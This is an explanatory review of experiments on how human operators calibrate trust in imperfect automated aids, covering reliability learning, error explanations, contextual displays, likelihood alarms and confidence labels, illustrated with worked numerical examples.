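A proper test would recruit all participants for the same experiment and randomly assign them to different instructions of equal length. One group would learn only that the monitor sometimes fails. A second would also learn its average reliability, and a third would learn the conditions in which it fails more often. All groups would face the same malfunctions and have the same priorities for the three tasks. The experimenters could give the instructions in writing to keep their own expectations from affecting the briefings.

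The comparison with the group that received only a warning is the most important, because it separates the effect of knowing the conditions from that of general suspicion. The experiment should also include both constant and context-dependent reliability. If operators use the information as intended, they should check the gauges more in conditions where the monitor is less reliable and less where it is more reliable. If the information only makes them wary, they should check more in both conditions, and may do worse at tracking or fuel management as a result. Another group could receive false information about when the monitor fails. If that group improved as much as the correctly informed group, the content of the information would not explain the improvement.

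### Learning reliability from experience

Some evidence suggests that operators with several things to watch don't easily learn an aid's reliability from experience, so information about context may help them. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention relatively equally across the three.

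If each display had the same number of events, the least reliable one produced 60% of the errors but received only about a third of the attention. Participants detected a roughly similar share of the errors on each display, so most of the errors they missed would have been on the least reliable one. They also did worse under high workload, when they had the most to gain from directing their attention well.

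The participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This matters for the engine monitor because all its failures were misses. Unlike a false alarm, a miss does not draw the operator's attention to the place where the aid is wrong.

Operators who check a monitor too little also overlook some of its failures, which makes it seem to need little checking. In the MATB replication, nobody told participants when they had overlooked a failure. Suppose someone catches a third of the failures of a monitor that is 87.5% reliable. In an average block, this person could see the monitor correct 14 malfunctions and notice fewer than one that it missed, and would conclude that it was about 95% reliable. A monitor that was 56.25% reliable would similarly appear to be about 80% reliable.

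In *Near-Perfect Automation*, a study of people monitoring a system that rarely failed, trust ratings fell among participants who detected the automation's failures but rose among those who did not. Those who detected failures also looked longer at the central sensor feed and returned to it more often.

Full feedback removes this problem, but people still adjust slowly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from 240 students in three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship they learned whether the aid had been right, then estimated the probability that it would be right about the next one. The aid's reliability changed without warning, and in one condition it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships.

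The students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The aid's latest answer also had a large effect on them. Strickland and colleagues compared several models of how people might learn from each outcome. The best overall was built on a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how strongly each outcome changes the estimate. In the best model, a person keeps two estimates, one slow and one fast. They normally report the slow one but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold.

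For students whose aid began at 95%, the average values were about 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.30 for the threshold. Suppose both estimates are at 95% when the aid makes an error. The slow estimate falls to 92% and the fast one to 62%. The gap just exceeds the threshold, so the person reports 62%. If the aid is right about the next ship, the fast estimate rises to 75%, the gap falls below the threshold, and the person reports 92% again. A single error has briefly cut the reported reliability by a third, even though an aid that is 95% reliable should make one error in every 20 cases.

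The slow estimate has the opposite weakness of lagging behind real changes. If the aid's true reliability drops from 95% to 55%, the slow estimate will on average still be about 67% after 40 ships, just as reliability changes again. Correct information about the change could reduce much of this delay and keep operators from overreacting to one error in good conditions.

If people in the MATB experiments updated their estimates at the same slow rate, those with variable reliability may not have followed each change. The monitor's reliability changed after only 16 malfunctions. Even if they had noticed every outcome, an estimate that started at 87.5% would have fallen only to about 75% by the end of a bad block. They may have stayed alert because they had seen many failures, without knowing whether the current block was good or bad. That would fit their better detection even in blocks where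 the monitor was 87.5% reliable.

However, the ship task differed from the engine task, and people did not all learn in the same way. Among the students whose answers clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fit best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. Some of those students may not have been trying to learn.

Estimates of reliability also differ from trust. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which participants received immediate feedback on their performance while the automation's reliability changed. Its initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust did not follow the later changes. Trust ratings therefore might not show a change in what operators know about an aid.

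Strickland and colleagues note that their students had only one task, and that people with several may keep relying on an old estimate of an aid's reliability when they are busy. The ship-classifying aid's errors were also unrelated to the ships' features, so the students had no pattern to discover. Operators whose aid fails mainly in recognisable situations might learn faster than these students did, provided they notice the failures and connect them with the situation.

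## Explaining why and where an aid makes mistakes

The engine-monitoring experiment could not show whether operators benefited from knowing the conditions in which the monitor failed, or only from being reminded that it could fail. Other experimenters gave people different facts about an aid's errors. Some of these facts help an operator predict the next error, while others mainly change how much the operator trusts the aid.

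### Four kinds of message

Suppose a program searches 200 aerial photographs for lost hikers and reports "person" or "no person" for each. Half of the photographs show a person. The program makes 40 errors, of which 30 are false alarms and 10 misses. Thirty-two of the errors occur in the 60 photographs with long shadows, because a shadow can look like a person or hide one. The program's designers could tell the operator any of the following.

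| Kind of message | Example | Chance that the next report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | One report in five is wrong | 20% for every report |
| Type of error | Three-quarters of the errors are false alarms | 25% for "person", 12.5% for "no person" |
| Conditions | Most errors occur in photographs with long shadows | 53% with long shadows, 6% without |
| Cause | Shadows can look like people or hide them | Depends on what the operator sees in the photograph |

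An operator who knows only the error rate has the same reason to doubt every report. Knowing the type of error helps a little, because "person" reports deserve more doubt than "no person" reports. But both kinds are far more likely to be right than wrong, so an operator with no other evidence should accept them all. Only an operator who knows the conditions in which the aid tends to fail can pick out a group of 60 photographs that contains most of the errors.

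Knowing the cause of an aid's mistakes can help operators in situations that nobody has tested. An operator who knows that shadows mislead the program can doubt a "person" report beside a fence post, even if the designers never measured its accuracy near fence posts. But the cause has to point to something the operator can see. "The program had too few training examples" may be true, but it doesn't help the operator tell which report is wrong.

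### Explaining the cause of errors

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, examined how explaining an aid's errors affects trust and reliance. In three studies, students at Cameron University had an automated aid to help them decide whether each slide of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, contained a camouflaged soldier.

The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even if it was reliable. Students who were told why the aid might make mistakes did not lose trust in this way. They trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

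The explanation can therefore reduce disuse of a good aid and increase misuse of a poor one. Suppose a student working alone would get 80 of 100 slides right, and the student's errors are unrelated to the aid's. The table shows how many slides the student gets right after following the aid in some of the cases where they disagree.

| Share of disagreements in which the student follows the aid | Right answers with an aid that is 90% reliable | Right answers with an aid that is 60% reliable |
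|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 | 76 |
| 50% | 85 | 70 |

If an explanation raises the share from 20% to 50%, the student gains three right answers with the better aid and loses six with the worse one. These figures are invented, but they show why greater reliance is not good in itself. The student's bias has shifted towards agreeing with the aid, but d' has not improved.

Explaining an error may raise trust by making the error seem like an exception. Someone who sees an aid miss an obvious soldier might decide that it is broken, but can keep trusting it elsewhere if they know a plausible reason for the miss. This helps when people overreact to single errors, as the students in the ship-classification experiments did. But an explanation reassures people regardless of how often the aid errs, so designers who explain errors should also give the error rate to keep people from mistaking a common fault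 for a rare one.

In such studies, it is hard to tell whether an explanation reassures operators or helps them predict the aid's mistakes, because a good one could do both. As with the engine monitor, a comparison group given an equally plausible but uninformative message would help to distinguish the two effects.

### Telling mine hunters how many false alarms to expect

Telling people how often an automated aid made errors, and of what type, did not significantly improve detection in a simulated search for underwater mines. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 adults from a university community to find mines in sonar images of the seafloor. Half of the images contained an artificial mine. In two blocks of 100 images, a target recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

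The system ran at a different setting in each block. It was 83% reliable at both, but one setting produced more false alarms and the other more misses. The last two columns below follow from the error counts.

| Setting | False alarms (50 images without a mine) | Misses (50 images with a mine) | Images with a rectangle that contained a mine | Images without a rectangle that contained no mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
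| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 | 39 of 45 (87%) | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 | 45 of 57 (79%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

The experimenters randomly assigned participants to two groups and, before each block with the system, told one group the setting and the false-alarm rate to expect. The other group knew that the system was imperfect and had seen examples of its errors, but did not know the rate.

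The informed group did not have a significantly higher d', which measures how well people told images with a mine from images without one. Although d' does not measure how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice, it is still a fair test of the message, because anyone who caught more of the system's errors without rejecting more of its good advice would also have found mines more accurately.

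Across both groups, participants using the system were correct on 81% of images at the low setting and 82% at the high setting. They were correct on 84% in their second block without the system, and the system alone was correct on 83%. So people and the system together did no better than either did alone, and at the high setting participants' d' was significantly lower than in that second unaided block.

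The table helps to explain why the message had so little effect. Moving from the low to the high setting lowers the chance that a rectangle is correct from 87% to 79%, and raises the chance that the absence of a rectangle is correct from 80% to 88%. All four figures are well above 50%. A participant who knows the setting should require slightly more or less contrary evidence before overruling the system, but still can't tell which rectangles are false.

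The message was also partly wrong. The script gave participants false alarm rates of 24% or 12% of trials, but these were percentages of the images without a mine. The true rates across all images were 12% and 6%. A participant who took the 24% literally would expect 24 of the 57 rectangles at the high setting to be false, when only 12 were. The printed script also seems to pair the high setting with fewer detected mines, although the system detected more at that setting. This may only be a slip in the published wording. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against accurate messages than it first appears.

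Knowing the rate did raise trust ratings and keep response bias steadier. Among uninformed participants, the bias measure fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high setting, meaning they were more willing to report a mine when the system reported more of them. The informed group's bias barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. A steady bias was reasonable because half of the images contained a mine at both settings.

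Knocton and colleagues suggest that informed participants may pay more attention to the system's cues and intervene when the cues seem wrong, which could improve performance over time. But their results show only the steadier bias. The information did not affect response times, so there is no sign that it made people check the images for longer.

Trained sonar operators might make better use of the same information. Participants in this study were novices who received no feedback on their decisions outside training, and Knocton and colleagues point out that novices can easily mistake a false alarm for a real detection. The informed group's d' was slightly but not significantly higher, so a small benefit is still possible.

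### Displaying the conditions behind a recommendation

The mine hunters heard about the system's errors before each block of images and had to apply that information to every image. An aid can instead display, beside each recommendation, the current state of whatever affects its reliability. Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, using a simulated task in which people quickly reassigned surveillance aircraft and similar assets.

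The 17 participants did the task by hand, with an aid that recommended decisions, or with an aid that also displayed contextual information about the mission. Both aids were 80% reliable. The experimenters made the task either more or less demanding, and measured how much surveillance coverage the participants achieved and how quickly they replanned routes.

When the aid was right, participants got significantly better coverage than by hand. Performance fell when the aid was imperfect, but the contextual information offset some of the loss. This supports the idea that people handle wrong advice better when they can see the conditions that affect it.

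Contextual information, like a confidence figure, can change from one recommendation to the next, but operators must work out for themselves how it affects the recommendation. Suppose a recommended route depends on a weather report that is six hours old. An aid might display 60% confidence, or it might display the age of the report. Judging how much the age matters takes more work, but it lets operators use knowledge that the aid lacks. An operator who has just heard from a pilot that the weather has not changed can safely ignore the age of the report, but could not tell from the 60% alone that the pilot's message was relevant.

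The study's small size limits what it can show. It had only 17 participants, and because the aid was 80% reliable, only about one recommendation in five tested how they handled wrong advice. Coverage also depends on both whether people reject the right recommendations and what they do next, so the improvement could come from catching more errors, choosing better routes afterwards, or both.

### Telling lay users about an AI model's limitations

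People who use a medical AI model at home may know much less about the task than a surveillance operator. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lay users judge such a model better after learning about its limitations. (XAI, or explainable AI, is AI that comes with some account of how it reached its output.) The 418 participants, a sample of UK adults stratified by age, sex and region, each rated 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

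Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the model, and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those in the model's training data. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11, so the model strongly predicted melanoma for an image unlike those it was trained on.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions:

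- **Low information:** no example predictions.
- **Positive examples:** two predictions in which the model was particularly confident.
- **Negative examples:** two predictions in which it was particularly unconfident.
- **Full disclosure:** one confident and one unconfident prediction.
- **Limitations:** the same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the prediction.

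Participants who learned about the model's limitations, including that a small change to a photograph could alter the diagnosis, rated their trust in its predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 in the low-information group, which saw no examples. They also estimated the model's accuracy about six points higher. Dzindolet and colleagues similarly found that explaining errors raised trust.

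The limitations themselves did not necessarily raise trust, because the low-information group had also seen no examples. The full-disclosure group is a better comparison, because it differed from the limitations group only in the demonstration with altered images. Its average trust rating was about 71, and the two-point difference between these groups was not statistically significant.

Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration by comparing participants' ratings with six measures of the model's performance. They conclude that disclosing limitations affected calibration for the ratings of individual cases, but not for a general trust questionnaire. For the individual ratings, the effect on trust appeared with only three of the six measures, and the researchers describe the differences as inconsistent.

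Ventura and colleagues found that calibration was much more strongly related to the set of 15 cases a participant saw than to the introduction. For the trust ratings, the set explained about 31% of the variation in calibration on average, while the introduction added about 3%. They infer that participants noticed how good the predictions in their set were. That inference is doubtful because most of the calibration measures compared ratings with the model's performance on the particular set, which differed between sets. If every participant had rated every prediction at 70, the gap between ratings and performance would still have varied from set to set. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is better evidence of how much participants noticed.

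Calibration did not improve with experience over the 15 cases either. This is unsurprising, because participants could not find out whether a prediction they trusted was right. They had learned a simple rule for recognising melanoma, based on features such as asymmetry and an uneven border, but only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses.

Participants rated predictions and did not have to accept or reject them, so the study cannot show whether the introduction reduced misuse or disuse. Average ratings also do not show whether people knew which predictions to doubt.

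The information about limitations might have been more useful with an interface that let participants take their own photographs. Someone who knows that a slight rotation can change the result could photograph the lesion several times and check whether the predictions agree. A large disagreement would be a good reason to distrust them all and see a doctor. Participants in the study saw only fixed images, and they could not tell from a single image whether a small rotation would have changed its score.

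### Recognising the condition and acting on it

Telling operators the conditions in which an aid performs poorly can improve their decisions only if they recognise those conditions when they have to decide and have something better to rely on than the aid's advice. The table compares four operators in the earlier example of the program that searches for hikers. Unless otherwise noted, an operator who examines a photograph without the program's help is right 80% of the time.

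| What the operator does | Errors in 200 photographs |
|---|---|
| Accepts every report | 40 |
| Recognises long shadows and judges those 60 photographs without the program | 20 |
| Recognises long shadows but can only guess in those 60 photographs | 38 |
| Cannot recognise long shadows and judges a random half of all photographs without the program | 40 |

The operator who meets both requirements halves the errors and examines only 60 photographs. The operator who knows exactly where the program is weak but can only guess gains almost nothing. The operator who cannot recognise the condition examines 100 photographs for no gain, avoiding some of the program's errors but introducing as many new ones in photographs it had classified correctly.

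An operator who lacks better evidence and can only guess might instead ask for another photograph when the sun is higher, or send a search team to the spot.

The experiments fit this account fairly well, although none varied the two requirements separately. The surveillance operators could see the relevant conditions and knew how to do the task by hand, and the information reduced some of the harm from wrong advice. The mine hunters could examine the sonar images themselves, but the false-alarm rate did not direct them to any particular image. The people rating skin lesions had a reliability score for each case but little independent evidence about the diagnosis.

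Before writing a briefing, designers can run a simple test of whether operators recognize the conditions in which the aid is weak. They can give operators a set of past cases and ask them to pick out those in which these conditions were present. If operators cannot do this reliably, the display should show when the conditions are present, or the aid's confidence estimate should account for them.

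## Alarms that state how likely the danger is

An operator who knows that shadows mislead a program can look for shadows, but operators of alarms often have no similar cue. For example, a person who hears a smoke detector in a distant building cannot see what set it off. The detector either sounds or stays silent, whereas a likelihood alarm has three or more levels, such as green, yellow and red, that show how probable the hazard is.

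### Why most alarms for rare hazards are false

Suppose an alarm checks 10,000 readings from a pipeline, of which 100 come from real leaks. It sounds for 90% of the leak readings and 10% of the normal ones, which gives it a sensitivity (d') of about 2.6. It therefore produces 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only 8.3% of its alarms are true. If half of the readings came from leaks, 90% of its alarms would be true.

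The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, which operators experience directly. It depends on how common the hazard is as well as on how good the alarm is. Designers usually lower it by setting a very low threshold for an alarm, to miss as few hazards as possible. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft.

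*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports tests of how people respond to alarms when only the frequency of the hazard changes. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which required subtracting one number from another, and decided whether to rework each container that went through an automatic quality check. The check flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones in every group. The share of bad containers varied between groups from about 5% to about 82%, so the share of alarms that were correct varied from 10% to 90%. Participants could not inspect the containers themselves.

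By the second block, participants responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all when 70% or 90% were true. Of the 35 people in the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

Researchers call the neglect of alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. This neglect isn't necessarily careless. Participants gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, so anyone whose alarms were mostly false scored best by ignoring them all. Those who responded to a fraction did worse. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who responds to 30% of them at random decides correctly 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores every alarm. But Manzey and colleagues point out that a rational strategy for maximizing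 the score is not necessarily safe.

### Splitting one alarm into two

A reading far above the threshold is more likely to come from a leak than one just above it, but an alarm with one threshold gives the same signal for both. A second, higher threshold separates them. The table assumes that readings with and without a leak follow normal curves with equal spread, and it sets the second threshold so that only about one in 740 readings without a leak exceeds it.

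| Signal | Leaks | Normal readings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Red alarm, after the split | 33 | 13 | 72% |
| Yellow warning, after the split | 57 | 977 | 5.5% |

The operator now has 46 alerts that are mostly true and 1,034 that are nearly all false, although the system detects leaks no better than before. Whether that helps depends on how much harm ignoring a leak does compared with responding needlessly.

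| Cost of ignoring a leak, relative to a needless response | Best use of the single alarm | Best use of the split alarm | Change in leaks handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Ignore it | Respond to red only | 33 more |
| 15 times | Always respond | Respond to red only | 57 fewer |
| 50 times | Always respond | Always respond | None |

The middle row shows a danger in the design. The split alarm lowers the operator's total loss from 990 to 868 by avoiding 977 needless responses, but it also gives the operator good reason to leave 57 leaks alone. An organisation that cares mainly about leaks might prefer the single alarm, provided its operators really do respond every time.

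Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a signal. An automated monitor gave them its estimate of how likely a signal was, either as a colour or in synthetic speech. The graded alarms could improve how people divided their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily demand more attention overall.

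### Three and four levels in the simulated plant

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared a plain alarm with a three-level one in participants who were also working on a second task. The plain alarm was true 43% of the time. The three-level system divided its alerts into red alarms, which were true 88% of the time, and yellow warnings, which were true 29%.

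Participants without access to other information responded to about 70% of the plain alarms. With the three-level system, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings, or 47% of all alerts. They ignored more alerts in total, but mostly those likely to be false. They also reported more trust in the three-level system and did better at both the alert task and the other task.

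In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) then tested whether a fourth level would help more. They randomly assigned 44 students to one of three systems in the same kind of simulated plant. About six containers a minute went through the quality check, and participants had five seconds to click "repair" after an alert. They lost two points for a wrong decision and earned 1.5 for a correct order for chemicals. Before the main block, participants practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the experimenters then told them how often each kind of alert was true.

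Thirty of the 100 containers in the main block were bad, and each system flagged 29 of them. The counts of true alerts below follow from the predictive values.

| System | Alert | Number | True | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
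| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

Participants made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The reduction came mainly from fewer needless repairs. The systems did not differ significantly in how many bad containers participants failed to repair or in how well participants performed on the ordering task.

According to Wiczorek and colleagues, the graded system did not improve ordering because users of the plain alarm responded to only about 55% of its alarms, compared with 70% in the earlier study. Those users were already spending less effort on alerts, so a graded system could save them less.

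The advantage of four levels over three is odd, because the fourth level did not improve the best possible score on the alerts. With three levels, the best policy was to repair after every red alarm and ignore every yellow warning, which gives 17 wrong decisions. The best policy with four levels also gives 17, because half of the amber warnings are true, so either response to them is wrong half the time. The average responses in the table imply about 22 wrong decisions with three levels and 18 with four. The extra level therefore seems to have helped by leading participants to stop responding to the least reliable warnings.

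Dividing the yellow warnings would help more if missing a bad container counted twice as heavily as making a needless repair. Responding would then be worthwhile whenever an alert had more than a one-in-three chance of being true. The amber warnings would exceed that threshold, but the undivided yellow warnings of the three-level system would not, and the lowest possible loss would fall from 32 to 23.

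Wiczorek and colleagues suggest another explanation. Participants mostly responded to red and amber and treated yellow like green, so they may have reduced the four levels to two. If so, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well. The Berlin researchers tested such an alarm in a later experiment. Both the stricter alarm and the four-level system helped participants tell bad containers from good ones better than the sensitive plain alarm did, and participants missed the fewest bad containers with the stricter alarm.

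The counts in the table make this less surprising. If an alarm sounded only for the red and amber cases, an operator who responded every time would miss only the seven of the 30 bad containers that the alarm overlooked. The average user of the sensitive plain alarm ignored about 13 bad containers that it had correctly flagged. An alarm that overlooks a few more hazards can therefore be safer, if operators then take it seriously. However, bad containers were common in this plant. In the pipeline example, a single alarm at the higher threshold would overlook 67 of the 100 leaks.

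### Hazards among the yellow warnings

More than half of the bad containers that the three-level system flagged got a yellow warning. Participants ignored 40 of the 52 yellow warnings and so missed about 12 bad containers, nearly as many as the 13 that users of the plain alarm ignored. If the mix of alerts was the same in Wiczorek and Manzey's study, its response rates imply that participants ignored about nine bad containers with the plain alarm and ten or eleven with the three-level system. In both cases, the three-level system cut needless repairs by about half but did little to prevent missed hazards.

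Other experiments have had conflicting results. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people with a likelihood alarm responded less often overall but more often to true alarms. The differences were clearest under a high workload. This may be because busy people ignore most plain alarms, so a likelihood level they believe gets them to respond to hazards they would otherwise have ignored. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one with student pilots.

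The experimenters also told participants in the simulated plant how often each kind of alert was true, and bad containers were frequent enough for participants to see this for themselves. Operators often lack these advantages. If only one yellow warning in 18 is true, as in the pipeline example, an operator could easily go through a shift without seeing a true one and conclude that yellow means safe.

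### Checking the uncertain alerts

A likelihood alarm can work as intended for operators who can check alerts against the underlying data, which researchers call alarm validity information. These operators can respond at once to alerts that are almost certainly true and check the uncertain ones, which leaves them more time for other work.

Suppose the pipeline operator has time to check only 100 alerts. Checking any 100 of the single alarms would reveal about eight leaks. Checking all 46 red alarms first, and then 54 of the yellow warnings, would reveal about 36, because a red alarm is more likely to indicate a real leak.

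An operator who checks every doubtful alert saves far fewer checks in total. Acting on the red alarms without checking them would save 46 of 1,080 checks, or about 4%. In the simulated plant, it would save 16 of 68, or about 24%, but lead to two needless repairs. So when hazards are rare, graded alarms free much attention only if operators leave some warnings unchecked. Freed attention is also of little use to people with no other task, which may be one reason confidence labels brought no overall benefit in an experiment on advice about uncrewed vehicles.

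Wiczorek and Manzey gave some participants the option to check alerts. This improved decisions about alerts with both the plain alarm and the three-level alarm, but it reduced performance on the other task only with the plain alarm. Overall performance was best when participants had both the three-level alarm and the option to check, which is the strongest evidence that the mechanism works.

Manzey and colleagues found that people check alarms far more than they need to. In their second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm by opening a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Being able to check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, participants checked almost all of them and responded correctly to 98%. When 70% were true, they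 responded correctly to only 82%, because they more often responded without checking.

Many participants accepted a 10% risk of a needless response when 90% of alarms were true, but hardly anyone accepted a 10% risk of ignoring a true alarm when 90% were false, even though the same points were at stake. Participants evidently felt that a miss was worse, as it would be in most real plants. Their caution reduced the number of orders they completed. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, participants completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment, where they could not check.

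A third experiment raised the time for a check to about 14 seconds, and participants still checked most alarms unless 90% were true. This may help to explain why *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found no benefit from likelihood alarms over plain alarms when checking was more burdensome. People who check doubtful alerts almost regardless of the burden will skip few of them with either system, even though more burdensome checks should in principle make it more valuable to know which ones to skip. Workload does change this behaviour. In a fourth experiment, which added another task, Manzey and colleagues found that how well checking protected against the cry-wolf effect depended on how busy people were.

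In a meta-analysis of many experiments, Schuler (2024), a University of Michigan dissertation titled *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that people were more likely to follow alarms without checking when more of the alarms were true, and that they checked more when the automation performed worse. They may have adjusted their checking more in response to missed hazards than to false alarms, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

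Schuler also found that people adjusted only slightly faster when they knew in advance how likely the automation's alarms and silences were to be correct. Participants learned from feedback after each trial, and came to accept some loss of accuracy to give more attention to a tracking task. The small effect of advance information suggests that prompt feedback teaches people much of what a briefing would. Advance information should help more where operators rarely find out whether an alarm was true.

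### When the data are hard to read

The heat image in the simulated plant removed all doubt, but an X-ray of a suitcase or a blurred radar image does not, so the operator has to weigh one uncertain judgement against another.

People are poor at judging how much to rely on an aid, even when it gives only plain alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort products by the length of bars on a screen. Half had an aid designed to be better than they were at telling faulty products from sound ones, and the other half had one designed to be worse. Those with the better aid relied on it too little, and were about as confident in their own judgement as in the aid. Feedback improved this. Those with the worse aid followed it to some extent when they should have ignored it, and feedback did not stop them.

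Graded alarms may make the problem worse when the aid is very good. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked graduate students to find knives, guns and other forbidden items in images of baggage. The plain aid displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded one added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for doubtful cases. When the aid was 90% reliable, participants' d' was significantly lower with graded messages than with plain ones, and averaged 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. They could have matched the aid by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", so they must have overruled it too often or in the wrong cases.

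Zhou concludes that likelihood alarms suit less reliable aids and plain alarms suit more reliable ones. The recommendation for less reliable aids has little support, because the two formats did not differ significantly when the aid was 70% or 80% reliable. The recommendation for more reliable aids is based on data from six people. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, although participants using likelihood alarms typically scored below the aid when it was 90% reliable.

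Operators who cannot see the data clearly may also be swayed by irrelevant information, such as how the aid is described. Spain and Bliss had students search radar images for targets with an aid that displayed its confidence. They described the aid to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete. The description made no significant difference when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the aid displayed 75% confidence, students reported a target in about 20 of 24 images if they believed the aid was advanced, and about 18 if they believed it was obsolete. At 50% confidence, the figures were about 16 and 13. At each confidence level, targets were equally common for both groups.

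## Confidence ratings on advice about uncrewed vehicles

An aid that recommends what to do can display its confidence much as a likelihood alarm does. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment with such an aid, which recommended uncrewed vehicles for missions. About half of the participants saw the aid's confidence labelled on each recommendation. They paid attention to the labels but did no better overall than those without them.

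### The missions and the labels

The 131 participants, all undergraduates, each completed 200 missions on a computer. In each mission, they chose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The screen showed each vehicle's scores and how much each score mattered for the mission. It also showed environmental factors such as rain, which changed a vehicle's scores if they lay on its path.

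Suppose arrival time counts for 80% of the decision. A drone would take 34 minutes and a boat 40, but rain on the drone's path would add 10 minutes, so the boat is the better choice. An aid that left out the rain would recommend the drone. The aid in the experiment made errors like this, either leaving out a relevant factor or miscalculating its effect.

Participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommended vehicle or choose the other one, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right. The aid was right on 75% of missions. Sixty-seven participants saw a label saying that the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence. The other 64 saw no label. The labels were accurate, as these counts per 100 missions show.

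| Label | Aid right | Aid wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The experimenters chose at random which of the aid's correct and incorrect recommendations would get each label. Missions marked "somewhat" contained more of the aid's errors, but there was no other reason for them to be harder. Participants could not have predicted the label by looking at the mission.

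### Results with and without labels

The table compares the two groups, then breaks down the results of the group with labels by the label on each mission. Times are for correct decisions only, and participants rated their workload from 1 to 10.

| | No labels | Labels, all missions | "Somewhat" only | "Highly" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .88 | .89 | .87 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .73 | .72 | .74 | .64 |
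| d' | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time (seconds) | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Workload | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

None of the differences between the first two columns was significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in trust either. The rates imply that both groups made about 84 or 85 right decisions per 100 missions.

The last two columns show that participants used the labels, accepting less advice when the aid was only somewhat confident. They also took longer over those missions and found them slightly harder. All the differences between these columns were significant except the one in d'.

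According to the experimenters, the labels had little overall effect because they were equally common and their effects roughly cancelled out. However, participants treated advice marked "somewhat" almost exactly as a group without labels treated all advice. They accepted advice marked "highly" more often than that group did, so per 100 missions they took about one more correct recommendation but missed about half an error more. This suggests that the "highly" label made people less suspicious while the "somewhat" label had almost no effect, but the experimenters did not test this comparison.

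### Why rejecting low-confidence advice did not pay

A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right on 75 of 100 missions. One who rejected only those marked "somewhat" would have avoided 20 errors but turned down 30 correct recommendations, and so been right on 65. Advice with either label was more likely to be right than wrong, so neither label was a good enough reason to reject it.

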